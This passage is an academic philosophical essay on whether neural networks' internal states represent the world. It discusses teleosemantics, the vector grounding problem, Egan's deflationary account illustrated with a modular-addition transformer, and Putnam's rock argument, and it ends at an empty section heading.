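The connection improves predictions, which is why it has its present strength. Training would have weakened it if it had made predictions worse, which distinguishes it from the man's grip on the pole. But training involves no population of rival networks and no reproduction. Even Garson's looser notion fits only roughly, because the algorithm adjusts a single set of weights instead of keeping some and discarding others. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference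 talk, leaves open whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can give states representational functions.

Teleosemantics requires selection to explain why a structure exists by what it does. Gradient descent meets this requirement, even though variants don't compete. In pre-training, it also does so without anyone judging what a feature is for, although people choose the data and the loss function. The lack of competition therefore seems a weak reason to deny that training can create functions, though it is harder to say which functions it creates.

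The absence of rain from the formula for Δw doesn't show that rain is irrelevant. A formula for the spread of a gene among frogs would include numbers of offspring but not flies, yet flies help explain why some frogs had more offspring than others. Similarly, rain may help explain why people write "umbrella" after certain passages.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He was illustrating a problem for early AI systems, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for networks that compute with vectors (lists of numbers), and ask whether a language model's states can be about things outside language, independently of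 how people interpret them.

They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding". A representation may be linked to sensory states, to other words, to a store of knowledge or to what the speakers in a conversation have agreed. Only the fifth kind, referential grounding, connects it to the thing in the world it is about. Even Cojocariu (2026), who thinks the problem remains unsolved, agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

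The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two requirements for referential grounding. A state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can meet both requirements without having a mind or understanding language.

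Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first requirement is fairly easy to meet. People write about rain because they have experienced it, so text carries information about rain, and training passes some of this information on to the model. Similarly, most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. In a 2026 post about the paper, they acknowledge that this comparison is limited, because people rely on testimony for some subjects while a text-only model relies on it for everything.

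Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that information can reach a model in this way but finds the account incomplete. A causal chain from a city to a name in the training data doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee thinks a model could do so by using many learned relations among words, and that any reference it achieves is derived from human practice. This argument concerns how a model uses inherited information and doesn't address the second requirement.

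### What pre-training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that models can meet the second requirement. The argument from pre-training is the more tentative. People can describe the same circumstances in a vast number of ways, so a network could predict their words more efficiently by tracking the circumstances than by memorising sequences of words. A single state that tracks rain, for example, could help to predict mentions of wet shoes, slow traffic and a cancelled match. If training favours that state because it tracks rain, the state acquires the function of tracking rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen mainly in limited domains with strict rules, such as board games, for which there is experimental evidence.

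*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also starts from teleosemantics but concludes that the activations and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics. The "umbrella" calculation fits this conclusion, because the frequencies determine the connection's final value.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar result for a simpler system. Word embeddings, such as those of fastText, typically come from an algorithm that learns to predict which words occur near one another. Mallory applies Millikan's theory to one such algorithm and argues that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states that describe and direct at once. A bee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees there. On Mallory's analysis, an embedding describes the contexts in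 which a word appears.

Mallory also argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. In many embedding systems, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". On this analysis, the match reflects a regularity in how people use the four words. But Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so the result doesn't automatically extend to a rain feature, especially one in a large transformer.

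Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher of language, imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model might predict the next token very well, which suggests that learning to predict tokens isn't enough to give a model functions involving the world. But teleosemantics doesn't require the learning procedure to be enough. Natural selection could produce the same tongue-flicking mechanism in a world where frogs ate drifting seeds, and the frogs' brain states would then represent seeds. A state's function depends on what explains success during training. Nothing outside the artificial language explains its patterns, but rain helps explain some of the patterns in our language.

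However, rain explains the patterns through the words, and Shea's theory requires the most direct explanation. For a feature that does little more than raise the probability of "umbrella", that explanation is the word's frequency. But if a feature helps to predict slow traffic in one passage and a cancelled match in another, "rain-words are likely next" describes it poorly, because the words have little in common except that people write them when it rains. The economy argument is more plausible here, although an opponent can still appeal to a richer pattern in what people write, as with the two villages. The answer may therefore differ from feature to feature, and nobody can work it out from the training objective alone.

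### What fine-tuning adds

The argument from fine-tuning is simpler. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same question and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an idealised case in which the raters consider only which answer is more truthful. If the question is whether it rained during a football match, training strengthens the states that help the model give the true answer, because those states carry information about the weather. The states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information. A model can have such states and still invent facts, because a state can have a function without always performing it.

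Grindrod finds it odd that a comparatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model's states have content, when models already write impressively before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states with content and a complicated system can produce impressive outputs without them.

Their reply answers the objection but doesn't show how much of the model acquires new functions. The rain feature probably formed in pre-training, and fine-tuning may barely affect it. If raters never see weather questions, it is hard to see how training could give the feature the function of tracking real weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such a limit and confine the argument to domains where fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

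A second difficulty, according to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, is that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. In the earlier Kraków example, raters who hadn't heard the news would keep approving "Warsaw".

The challenge seems right about models that learn facts only from people's opinions. Whenever a rater is wrong, the training signal follows the rater's belief instead of the fact, so by Shea's standard the belief explains the model's success more directly. One can reply that feedback need not be perfect to create a function, and that developers use human ratings because raters are often right, but the belief would still be the more direct explanation.

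This argument is less convincing where feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training recent robotics models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, preserves some states because those states help the system choose actions that achieve a result in the world. If a robot drops a cup, its grip has failed no matter what people believe. The same is true of a program that crashes when a training system runs it. In these cases, something in the world directly explains success, though it may be as narrow as the behaviour of a cup or a computer.

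Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no clear measure of success beyond the matching. SayCan uses a language model to break spoken instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures don't alter the language model.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* considers three options for a theory of representation in AI. Existing theories might apply to current systems as they stand, apply after important changes, or need to be replaced with a substantially different theory. The talk gives two reasons to doubt the first option: most of these systems are software with no direct causal contact with the world, and training may be the wrong kind of selection. The second option requires showing that indirect contact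 is enough, and that states of the world, rather than people's representations of them, explain what training selects. Otherwise, models would represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. The third option might be fruitful, but a new theory based on information and selection could amount to the second option, and a completely new one might give researchers no reason to apply the methods of cognitive science to networks.

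Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that the best theory for networks might differ from the ones they used, and might assign contents that are partly or wholly alien to us. Our rain feature, for example, might turn out to track conditions in which people stay indoors, including snow and curfews. None of the three candidate contents would then be right, but the feature would still be about the world.

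### Do the model's words mean anything?

A sentence can have a meaning that its producer's internal states lack. Grindrod doubts that language models have states with content of their own, but he uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that their outputs are meaningful. On this theory, speakers keep reproducing the word "rain" because it helps them and their hearers coordinate. Each use belongs to a lineage of earlier uses, which gives it its function whatever the speaker has in mind. A model that outputs "rain" has learned from that history where people use the word, unlike an ant that happens to trace the word in the sand, whose marks are not part of the lineage.

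Grindrod doesn't extend this to a program that predicts each word only from the word before. He thinks a large model's analysis of past usage captures the functions that explain why people repeat a word, whereas the simple program captures only shallow patterns. The difference looks like one of degree, since the simple program also outputs "rain" because people have used that word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires intentions which language models don't have. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and takes her to mean that, yet most people would judge that what she said is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention helps to determine what "bat" means on this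 occasion. They extend the point to all words, arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and that a speaker's intention is needed to settle which of many possible conventions applies. They think people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs.

This is a problem for Grindrod's use of Millikan, because "bat" belongs to two lineages. But a follower of Millikan can ask which lineage a particular use came from. If a model has been writing about caves, and its output depends on states shaped by earlier uses of the animal word, there is a fact about which word it reproduced, whether or not it had an intention. The same explanation fits Sita, whose idea of the animal caused her to say "bat". If a model produces the sentence with no context, and nothing inside it favours either word, the explanation doesn't determine which word it used, and Hattiangadi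 and Schoubye's conclusion is hard to avoid for that sentence. But their general conclusion depends on the premise that only intentions can select a convention, which the cave example gives a reason to doubt.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if a model's internal states represent the world and help to cause its words, then the words inherit a connection with the world. This account of meaningful outputs depends on their arguments about training, whereas Grindrod's could succeed even if those arguments fail.

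### Swampman and copied weights

Any theory that bases content on history must account for a duplicate with no history. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. Teleosemanticists usually say that the states of this copy, Swampman, have no content at first, although he behaves just as the original would.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. It would write the same sentences, but no selection has given its states functions, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. They add that its states at first carry no information about the world. But its activations would correlate with the weather as soon as people typed in weather reports. The missing selection history is therefore the more important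 difference, and even brief further training could begin to supply one.

When a company copies a trained model to another server, the copy has the same weights because training produced them in the original. Biological functions are inherited in a similar way, so a newborn animal's heart has the function of pumping before it has helped the animal survive. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the copy inherits the original's functions, even though a chance duplicate with the same weights has none.

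In another of Coelho Mollo and Millière's cases, one model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while a second is only pre-trained and by chance ends up with the same weights. States that get their content from fine-tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. The two models would respond identically to every prompt and every experiment, so a researcher would need their training records to know what their states represent.

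Many people find this hard to accept, but teleosemanticists can point out that they are not describing how we recognise thoughts in everyday life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they usually aim to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, and a liquid can look like water without being water. The difficulty is greater for researchers who want to use content in experiments. Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory of content for networks to help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a state. If two models have the same weights but different histories, every intervention has the same effect on both, so the difference in history cannot help with those predictions. It may still help to explain how the first model came to be good at its task, while the second model's success was luck.

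## What does a deflationary account say instead?

A trained model's history seems an odd place to look for the contents of its states if we want to know how the model works now. Egan similarly complains that teleosemantic theories appeal to what a brain structure evolved to do, which may not be what a scientist needs to know to explain how it works today.

Egan denies that representation requires a special relation to the world. She also holds that no state has its content essentially, so the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Finally, she claims that people always attribute content for some practical purpose, as a way of describing features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

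### The theory and the gloss

One of Egan's main examples is David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. Marr proposed that one component of the visual system filters the retinal image. It takes in the light intensity at each point, smooths out small fluctuations and outputs a measure of how the intensity changes across the image. The function it computes is called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The output changes sign where the brightness changes sharply.

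Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* divides an explanation like Marr's into the "computational theory proper" and an "intentional gloss" ("intentional" here means "about something"). The theory proper specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the algorithm it uses, the structures and processes involved, and eventually how brain cells realise them. It also includes an "ecological component", which consists of general facts about the animal's normal surroundings. In our world, for example, sharp changes in brightness that appear at several scales at once usually mark the boundary of an object or a change in surface or lighting, which explains why such a filter helps an animal to see.

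The theory proper assigns one kind of content, which Egan calls mathematical content. The filter's inputs represent numbers, and its outputs represent how those numbers change from point to point. This description doesn't depend on the filter's surroundings, so the same filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or inside an auditory system.

Egan's second example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the object it is reaching for. A sailor could use the same subtraction to locate treasure. If the ship is 2 miles east and 1 mile north of port, and the treasure is 5 miles east and 5 miles north of port, then the treasure is 3 miles east and 4 miles north of the ship.

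When a theorist says that a visual state represents an edge, or that a motor state represents the position of a cup, the content is of another kind, which Egan calls cognitive content. She places it in the gloss. Talk of representing edges connects the theory to the question we usually start with, such as how an animal knows where things are, which a theory about functions and brain cells doesn't obviously answer. It also helps people follow what happens to a signal as it passes through the system, and it can stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet.

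The gloss also lets us sort a system's results into accurate ones and mistakes. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the structure that edges normally trigger. The filter has computed its function correctly, but the result is wrong for the task of seeing what is where, so we say the system misrepresented a shadow as an edge. On Egan's account, a state can misrepresent only relative to a task like this.

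### How content changes with the question

The frog's tongue-flicking state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. Teleosemanticists disagree about which of these it represents. Egan says the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an explanation of how the state helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how the prey-catching mechanism works.

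The choice of content affects what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, its state is wrong if it means "fly" and right if it means "small dark moving thing". Most content-based accounts allow at most one of these verdicts to be correct, but on Egan's account each is correct relative to the explanation it belongs to.

Egan uses a thought experiment to show that the content assigned to a mechanism can change while the computational theory stays the same. She imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the textbook's author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows.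 Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn how anyone sees what is in front of them. The new edition gives the same computational theory as the old one, and "edgedow" fits the facts as well as "edge" does, but it is less useful to those readers.

A deflationary account still limits which contents we can assign. Egan says that we could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if the states tracked the market, which would almost certainly require a causal connection. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the capacity we want to explain. These requirements exclude most candidates but usually leave several, and we choose among those according to our purposes.

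### A network that adds numbers

Egan developed her account for brains, whose algorithms are mostly unknown. It is easier to apply to a network whose algorithm researchers have worked out. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 70 plus 60 is 17. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation about a circle.

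It first turns each number into a point on the circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network then combines the two rotations with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the network as rotating backwards by each possible answer c. The rotation gives c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

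For 70 plus 60 with a frequency of 1, each unit is about 3.19 degrees, so 70 lies at 223.0 degrees and 60 at 191.2 degrees. Their cosines are −0.73 and −0.98, and their sines are −0.68 and −0.19. The first identity gives 0.73 × 0.98 − 0.68 × 0.19, or about 0.59, and the second gives about 0.81. These are the cosine and sine of 54.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies.

The answer 17 therefore scores 1, but 18 scores 0.998, so this frequency barely separates them. Adding scores from other frequencies separates them clearly. At a frequency of 40, for example, 17 still scores 1 while 18 scores −0.61. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the trained network uses several frequencies.

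The theory proper of this network includes the function it computes (addition modulo 113), the algorithm, the parts of the activations that behave like sines and cosines, and the weights and hardware that produce them. It also includes the network's mathematical content, such as one state representing 70 and another representing the cosine of 223.0 degrees.

The theory would be incomplete without the algorithm, because networks can get the same answers in other ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers that used a different method, called "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock" method. Nanda and colleagues found that their network memorised examples before it built the general method. At that stage, the description "it adds the two numbers" would have fitted its answers to the memorised examples equally well, though the network was not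 yet rotating anything.

To see what a gloss would add, suppose a factory uses the network to plan work on a 113-day cycle. Today is day 70, and a clerk wants to know which day of the cycle it will be in 60 days. We can say that the output represents day 17. If a locksmith used the same network for a dial with 113 positions, we would say that the output represents one of those positions. The function, algorithm and weights are the same in both cases. If the clerk types 71 by mistake, the network gives 18, which is the correct sum modulo 113 but the wrong day. Facts about what the clerk types belong to the ecological component, and "day 17" belongs to the gloss.

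Michael Kirchhoff, in the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, argues that realism about neural computation faces a problem because discussions of it rely on idealised models. The description of the addition network is slightly idealised too, because the network's activations only approximate sines and cosines. But researchers can measure how good the approximation is, so the description still seems to be about something real.

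### A feature whose algorithm nobody knows

The rain feature from the previous section, which is active in text about rain, is a harder case for Egan. Researchers have every weight of the model, which nobody has for a brain. They could in principle list each multiplication and addition that leads from the text to the feature and from the feature to the next word. That list would be a complete causal description, but it would lack most of what Egan wants from a theory. It wouldn't identify an algorithm or show what the feature helps to compute in terms we already understand, such as addition or vector subtraction.

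So there is very little theory for an ascription of content to gloss. Egan recognises this situation in neuroscience, and says that an ascription shouldn't be called a gloss when there may be no theory yet to gloss. It serves instead as a placeholder. Researchers can use "this feature represents rain" to guide their search for the earlier states that activate the feature in passages about rain and the later states that use it. If they eventually find an algorithm, they may keep the phrase as a gloss on it or replace the phrase with a better one.

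Egan still requires a representation to have a vehicle, an internal state or process that helps produce the behaviour. Some Bayesian theories of perception describe the brain as estimating probabilities without specifying any states or processes that do the estimating. She concludes that these theories are not yet committed to representations, and sums up her reason as "no vehicles, no representations". A neural network model does posit representations if it identifies patterns of activation that help produce the behaviour and someone assigns contents to them in a suitable gloss. The rain feature could therefore qualify as a vehicle before anyone knows the whole algorithm, as long as it affects what the model does. If later layers did not use it, it would merely correlate with rain.

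Suppose someone asks why the model wrote "umbrella", and a researcher answers that it represented rain. For the addition network, we could replace such an answer with the steps of the algorithm. For this model, we can replace it with only two facts: text about rain activates the feature, and the feature makes "umbrella" more probable. On Egan's account, those facts are all the explanation we have so far, and saying that the model "represented" rain adds a suggestion about where to look next.

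Egan's account makes the dispute about the feature's content easier to settle, because she can use whichever content suits what we want to explain. "Rain-words are likely next" is useful for explaining why the model predicts text well, while "it is raining" is more useful for explaining why people can rely on its answers about the weather. A teleosemanticist, by contrast, has to find something in the training history that determines which content is correct.

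### Can vehicles be real if contents are only useful?

Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that she can't be both. Neuroscientists identify vehicles by looking for a signal that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the appearance of a cue, and provisionally saying that the signal represents it. Then they revise their idea of the vehicle. They may decide, for example, that it is the timing of a cell's impulses instead of their rate, or the activity of a population of cells instead of a single one. Since ascriptions of content guide this process, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to put content outside the theory and vehicles inside it. They suspect that Egan's view will collapse into pragmatism about both or realism about both.

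In the Brains Blog's *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists must look for an experimental variable to identify vehicles. Her earlier answer to William Bechtel, who had made a similar argument about place cells in rats, shows why she doesn't think this damages her account. She says the achievement of that research was to discover which locations the cells respond to and how the cells help to control behaviour. In her view, saying that the cells represent locations is a convenient way to describe these findings, and it also helped guide the search.

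This is a good answer about discovery, because how scientists found a structure doesn't determine what the structure is. But Mace and Roskies also raise a question about which structures there are to find. A layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers, and researchers could divide them into candidate vehicles in countless ways. Someone looking for rain will probably settle on a different direction from someone looking for gloomy moods. Egan can reply that each direction has its effects no matter who chose it. In the addition network, the algorithm gives a reason to prefer some directions to others, since those directions account for the answers. Until researchers have something similar for a language model, it is uncertain whether the directions they have labelled are parts of its real organisation.

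A commenter on Egan's summary objected that content comes in even earlier, in the questions theorists begin with. Asking how a frog catches its prey already describes the frog in terms of what it is doing and why, though one could describe the same events purely in terms of chemistry or heat. Egan replied that what is being explained can involve content even if the explanation doesn't. That seems right, since biochemistry similarly explains living things using molecules that are not alive.

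The commenter's second point is a bigger problem for Egan. Our interests also help decide which causes count as the mechanism, and she admits that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. If this doesn't make the mechanism a gloss, why should a similar dependence on our interests make content one? She has to reply that the mechanism causes what is being explained, whereas content plays no part in the explanation.

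### Face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content sometimes does explanatory work even by Egan's standards. Those standards require that scientists use content to distinguish kinds of states, and that something in nature, rather than convenience, determines the content.

The example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, including skin texture and colour. Each cell has its own 50 numbers, which describe what it responds to. The cell's output depends on the dot product of its list and the face's, which multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that since both kinds compute a dot product, scientists distinguish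 them by their content rather than their mathematical function.

But dot products with different lists of numbers are different functions. Suppose we describe a face with just one number for shape and one for appearance. A cell with the numbers 1 and 0 outputs the shape number, and a cell with 0 and 1 outputs the appearance number. Features in a language model are often dot products too, and nobody would conclude that a rain feature and a snow feature compute the same thing. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and points out that no mathematical principle determines a cell's numbers. They come from how it responds to real faces, and without that fact we couldn't explain how the animal recognises anyone. This is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what states respond to.

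Heemskerk replies that the ecological component consists of loose correlations. Faces usually come with hands, but hands don't help anyone recognise a face. Content requires more than correlation. Earlier parts of the system must be able to detect the feature, and later parts must be able to extract it from the cell's activity. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. If the cells it feeds treat every rate above 50 as 50, a scientist with an electrode can tell the colours apart but the rest of the brain can't. On Heemskerk's view, the neuron then doesn't represent the difference between green and blue to the brain.

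This condition gives a much better reason for choosing one content over another than ease of communication does, and it would apply well to language models, whose activations may contain information that later layers never use. But Egan could accept it as a more precise account of what causes what. The condition also doesn't yet explain error. If a shop mannequin activates a shape cell, the cell has responded correctly to the mannequin's shape, and we can call the response a mistake only if the task is to recognise living people. Heemskerk could count a cell's unusual responses as errors, but would need to explain why the usual response is the correct one.

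### Is mathematical content really content?

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir doubts that we can even say which function a system computes without considering what its states represent. Take an electrical gate whose output voltage is low when both inputs are low, and high otherwise. The gate computes "or" if high voltage means "true", but "and" if low voltage does. Shagrir describes two ways of connecting the gate to touch sensors and a mechanical arm. We would explain the arm's movement by "or" in one case and by "and" in the other, and Shagrir suggests that this depends on what the voltages represent about the arm's surroundings.

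The addition network has a similar ambiguity. One can read its symbol for 0 as 1, its symbol for 1 as 4, its symbol for 2 as 16, and so on, multiplying by 4 each time and keeping only the remainder after division by 227. Given the symbols for 1 and 2, the network produces the symbol for 3. On the new reading, it has multiplied 4 by 16 to get 64. This works for all 113 symbols, because 113 multiplications by 4 bring the remainder back to 1. So one can describe the same network, with the same weights, as adding or as multiplying.

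Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, also criticises the explanatory role that Egan gives to mathematical content. Shagrir reports that Egan replied that deviant interpretations don't help to explain the capacity in question. This rules out interpreting the network as multiplying if we want to explain how it adds, but someone who used it to multiply would want that interpretation. Mathematical content then depends partly on our purposes, as the choice between "fly" and "frog food" does.

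Egan's recent summary seems to allow for this. She says there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, and that the description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind the capacity. Orlandi explains that Egan's 2025 book compares such descriptions to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has no deep relationship with the number seven, which only gives its place on a scale. Addition and multiplication could similarly be two scales for one causal organisation. Orlandi asks whether "content" is then the right word for what the scale provides. It probably isn't, but Egan's account doesn't need the word, because the organisation of the network is real under either description.

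Egan uses the same comparison for thoughts. On an imagined planet, the lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition, and one person there is a physical duplicate of someone on Earth. We describe the person on Earth as thinking about water and the duplicate as thinking about "twater". Egan says the two descriptions pick out the same internal state, just as 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that the two numbers refer to one property, while "water" and "twater" refer to different substances. But the comparison concerns the internal states, which are physically alike. The objection succeeds only if surroundings help determine which mental state a thinker is in, as Tyler Burge has argued and Egan denies.

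### Does it follow that nothing really represents?

Orlandi thinks that Egan concludes too much from cases like the frog's, because our inability to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing or that our interests decide what it represents. Suppose an electric current in the optic nerve triggers the frog's state when the tank is empty. The state is then wrong whether it means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", so perhaps it has a rough content that leaves only cases like the pellet undecided. A deflationist can answer that the state also correlates with a certain pattern in the optic nerve, and that if it represents that pattern, it wasn't wrong in the empty tank. Orlandi therefore needs a way to rule out the nerve pattern as the content, but may not need a way to choose between flies and food.

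Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had another content. A filter in the ear might compute the same function as Marr's filter in the eye, but it is debatable whether their states would be of the same kind. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Egan could reply that it is one instrument with two uses, but the one in the garage still measures tyre pressure. Similarly, a state's content could be a fact about it in its present setting, even if the state might have had a different content elsewhere.

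Orlandi adds that realists will ask why Egan's mathematical descriptions predict a system's behaviour so well, and will answer that the system really computes with states that have content. For the addition network, there is another answer, and it is complete. Training adjusted the weights until the activations behaved approximately like sines and cosines, and trigonometric identities guarantee that such quantities combine to give the right sum. We can't yet explain the rain feature in this way, so the realist's question remains open there.

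In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta accepts that scientists don't need content in their explanations but denies that this is evidence against content. The argument relies on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the "space of causes", where things happen because of other things, and the "space of reasons", where beliefs can be justified or mistaken. If science's own ground rules limit it to causes, the absence of content from its theories simply follows from those rules. Egan writes in her book that representation and content will eventually drop out of any naturalistic account of our capacities. Chirimuuta replies that they were excluded from the start, so we have no reason to think them less real than causes.

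This is a serious objection to inferring from Egan's account of science that human thoughts aren't really about anything. It has less effect on her account of what researchers do when they label a brain cell or a unit in a network, and Chirimuuta largely accepts that account. It also doesn't directly support the claim that a network's states have content, because one would first have to show that the network belongs in the space of reasons.

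### How does this differ from giving up representation?

*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes William Ramsey's challenge to theories that posit representations. Cognitive science needs representations to play a certain role, and Ramsey thinks a state must meet this "job description" to count as one. A state that just passes on an effect from one part of a system to the next is a "mere causal relay", and he regards the internal states of many neural network models this way.

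Philosophers disagree about whether some simple machines contain representations. In James Watt's governor, weighted arms rise as a steam engine speeds up, and their movement partly closes a valve, which slows the engine down. Ramsey denies that the angle of the arms represents the speed. But he thinks that a groove that steers a toy car through an S-shaped tunnel does represent the tunnel, because it has the same shape. According to Egan, François Tonneau objected that by this standard a key represents a lock. Egan thinks that we learn little from intuitions about such machines, and asks only when a theory of a cognitive capacity is committed to representations.

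Egan answers that a state in such a theory is a representation, and not a mere relay, if the theorist's interpretation assigns it a content. This may seem too easy, since writing "verb" next to an activation doesn't change what the activation does. Egan agrees, but rejects the parts of the job description that would require more. Ramsey wants content to be causally relevant to what a state does, but Egan replies that content is abstract and causes nothing. Assigning the frog's state the content "fly" draws attention to what normally triggers it, while "frog food" draws attention to the benefits that normally follow. Ramsey also says that a theory shouldn't explain representation away. Egan replies that successful reductions often seem to do this. Biochemists, for example, explained life without the special vital force that people had believed in.

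Egan keeps the word "representation" because she thinks representational content connects theories of cognition to the questions common sense raised. In a reply to Mohan Matthen, she says that a theory which departs from common sense must "double back" and show that it has answered those questions. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflationists remove the main motive for positing mental representations, and that if their arguments succeed, they give us reason to think that some forms of cognition have no content. Noam Chomsky comes close to this position. He keeps the word but says that scientific theories of vision and language have no place for what representations are of. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan objects that too many internal states would then count as representations, and that the theory would lose its connection with the abilities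 we wanted to understand.

*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* defends a related view called methodological nominalism. This view leaves open whether some property makes a state a representation. It concerns how the notion of representation helps scientists build and understand models of the brain's causal structure. A realist about content could accept this as a method. Egan goes further by denying that the notion refers to a special relation to the world.

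Egan and someone who gave up the idea of representation entirely would agree about every step the addition network takes from its inputs to its answer, and the second person would lose little by not saying that a state represents 70. But if researchers gave up the idea that the rain feature represents rain, they would lose a hypothesis that guides their search and be left with a long list of multiplications. Talk of content is therefore most useful where we understand a network least. That is a reason to keep using it, but on Egan's account there is no further fact about whether the feature really represents rain.

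## If content depends on interpretation, can anything be read as representing anything?

If people choose contents because they are useful, what stops them from choosing any content they like? Egan answers that the system's causal organisation limits the choice. Her adding machine needs one mapping from physical states to numerals and another from numerals to numbers, and what the machine does is supposed to constrain both. But some philosophers have argued that nothing constrains even the first mapping, so any object can count as running any program. If so, a rock would be as good an adding machine as a calculator, and its states would represent numbers just as well.

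### A rock that runs a traffic light

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. A British traffic light, for example, cycles through four states, from red to red and amber together, then to green, then to amber alone, and back to red.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every automaton of this type. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the argument in detail, and we can adapt it to the traffic light.

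Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it slightly. Let s1 be the set of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute after 12:00, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s8, which ends at 12:08. The rock never repeats a state, so no exact state belongs to two of these sets. Now let "red" mean that the rock is in s1 or s5, "red and amber" that it is in s2 or s6, "green" s3 or s7, and "amber" s4 or s8. Under these definitions, the rock goes through a traffic light's cycle twice in eight minutes. Putnam adds that each state causes the next, since the laws of nature and the rock's surroundings determine how it changes.

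Different groupings would make the same rock run the cycle backwards, or run a washing machine's program. The argument resembles Newman's objection to structural correspondence, because we build the match after seeing what it has to fit. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right automaton. If he is right, that view implies that rocks have minds.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reaches a similar conclusion with less detail. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs.

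### What the rock would have done

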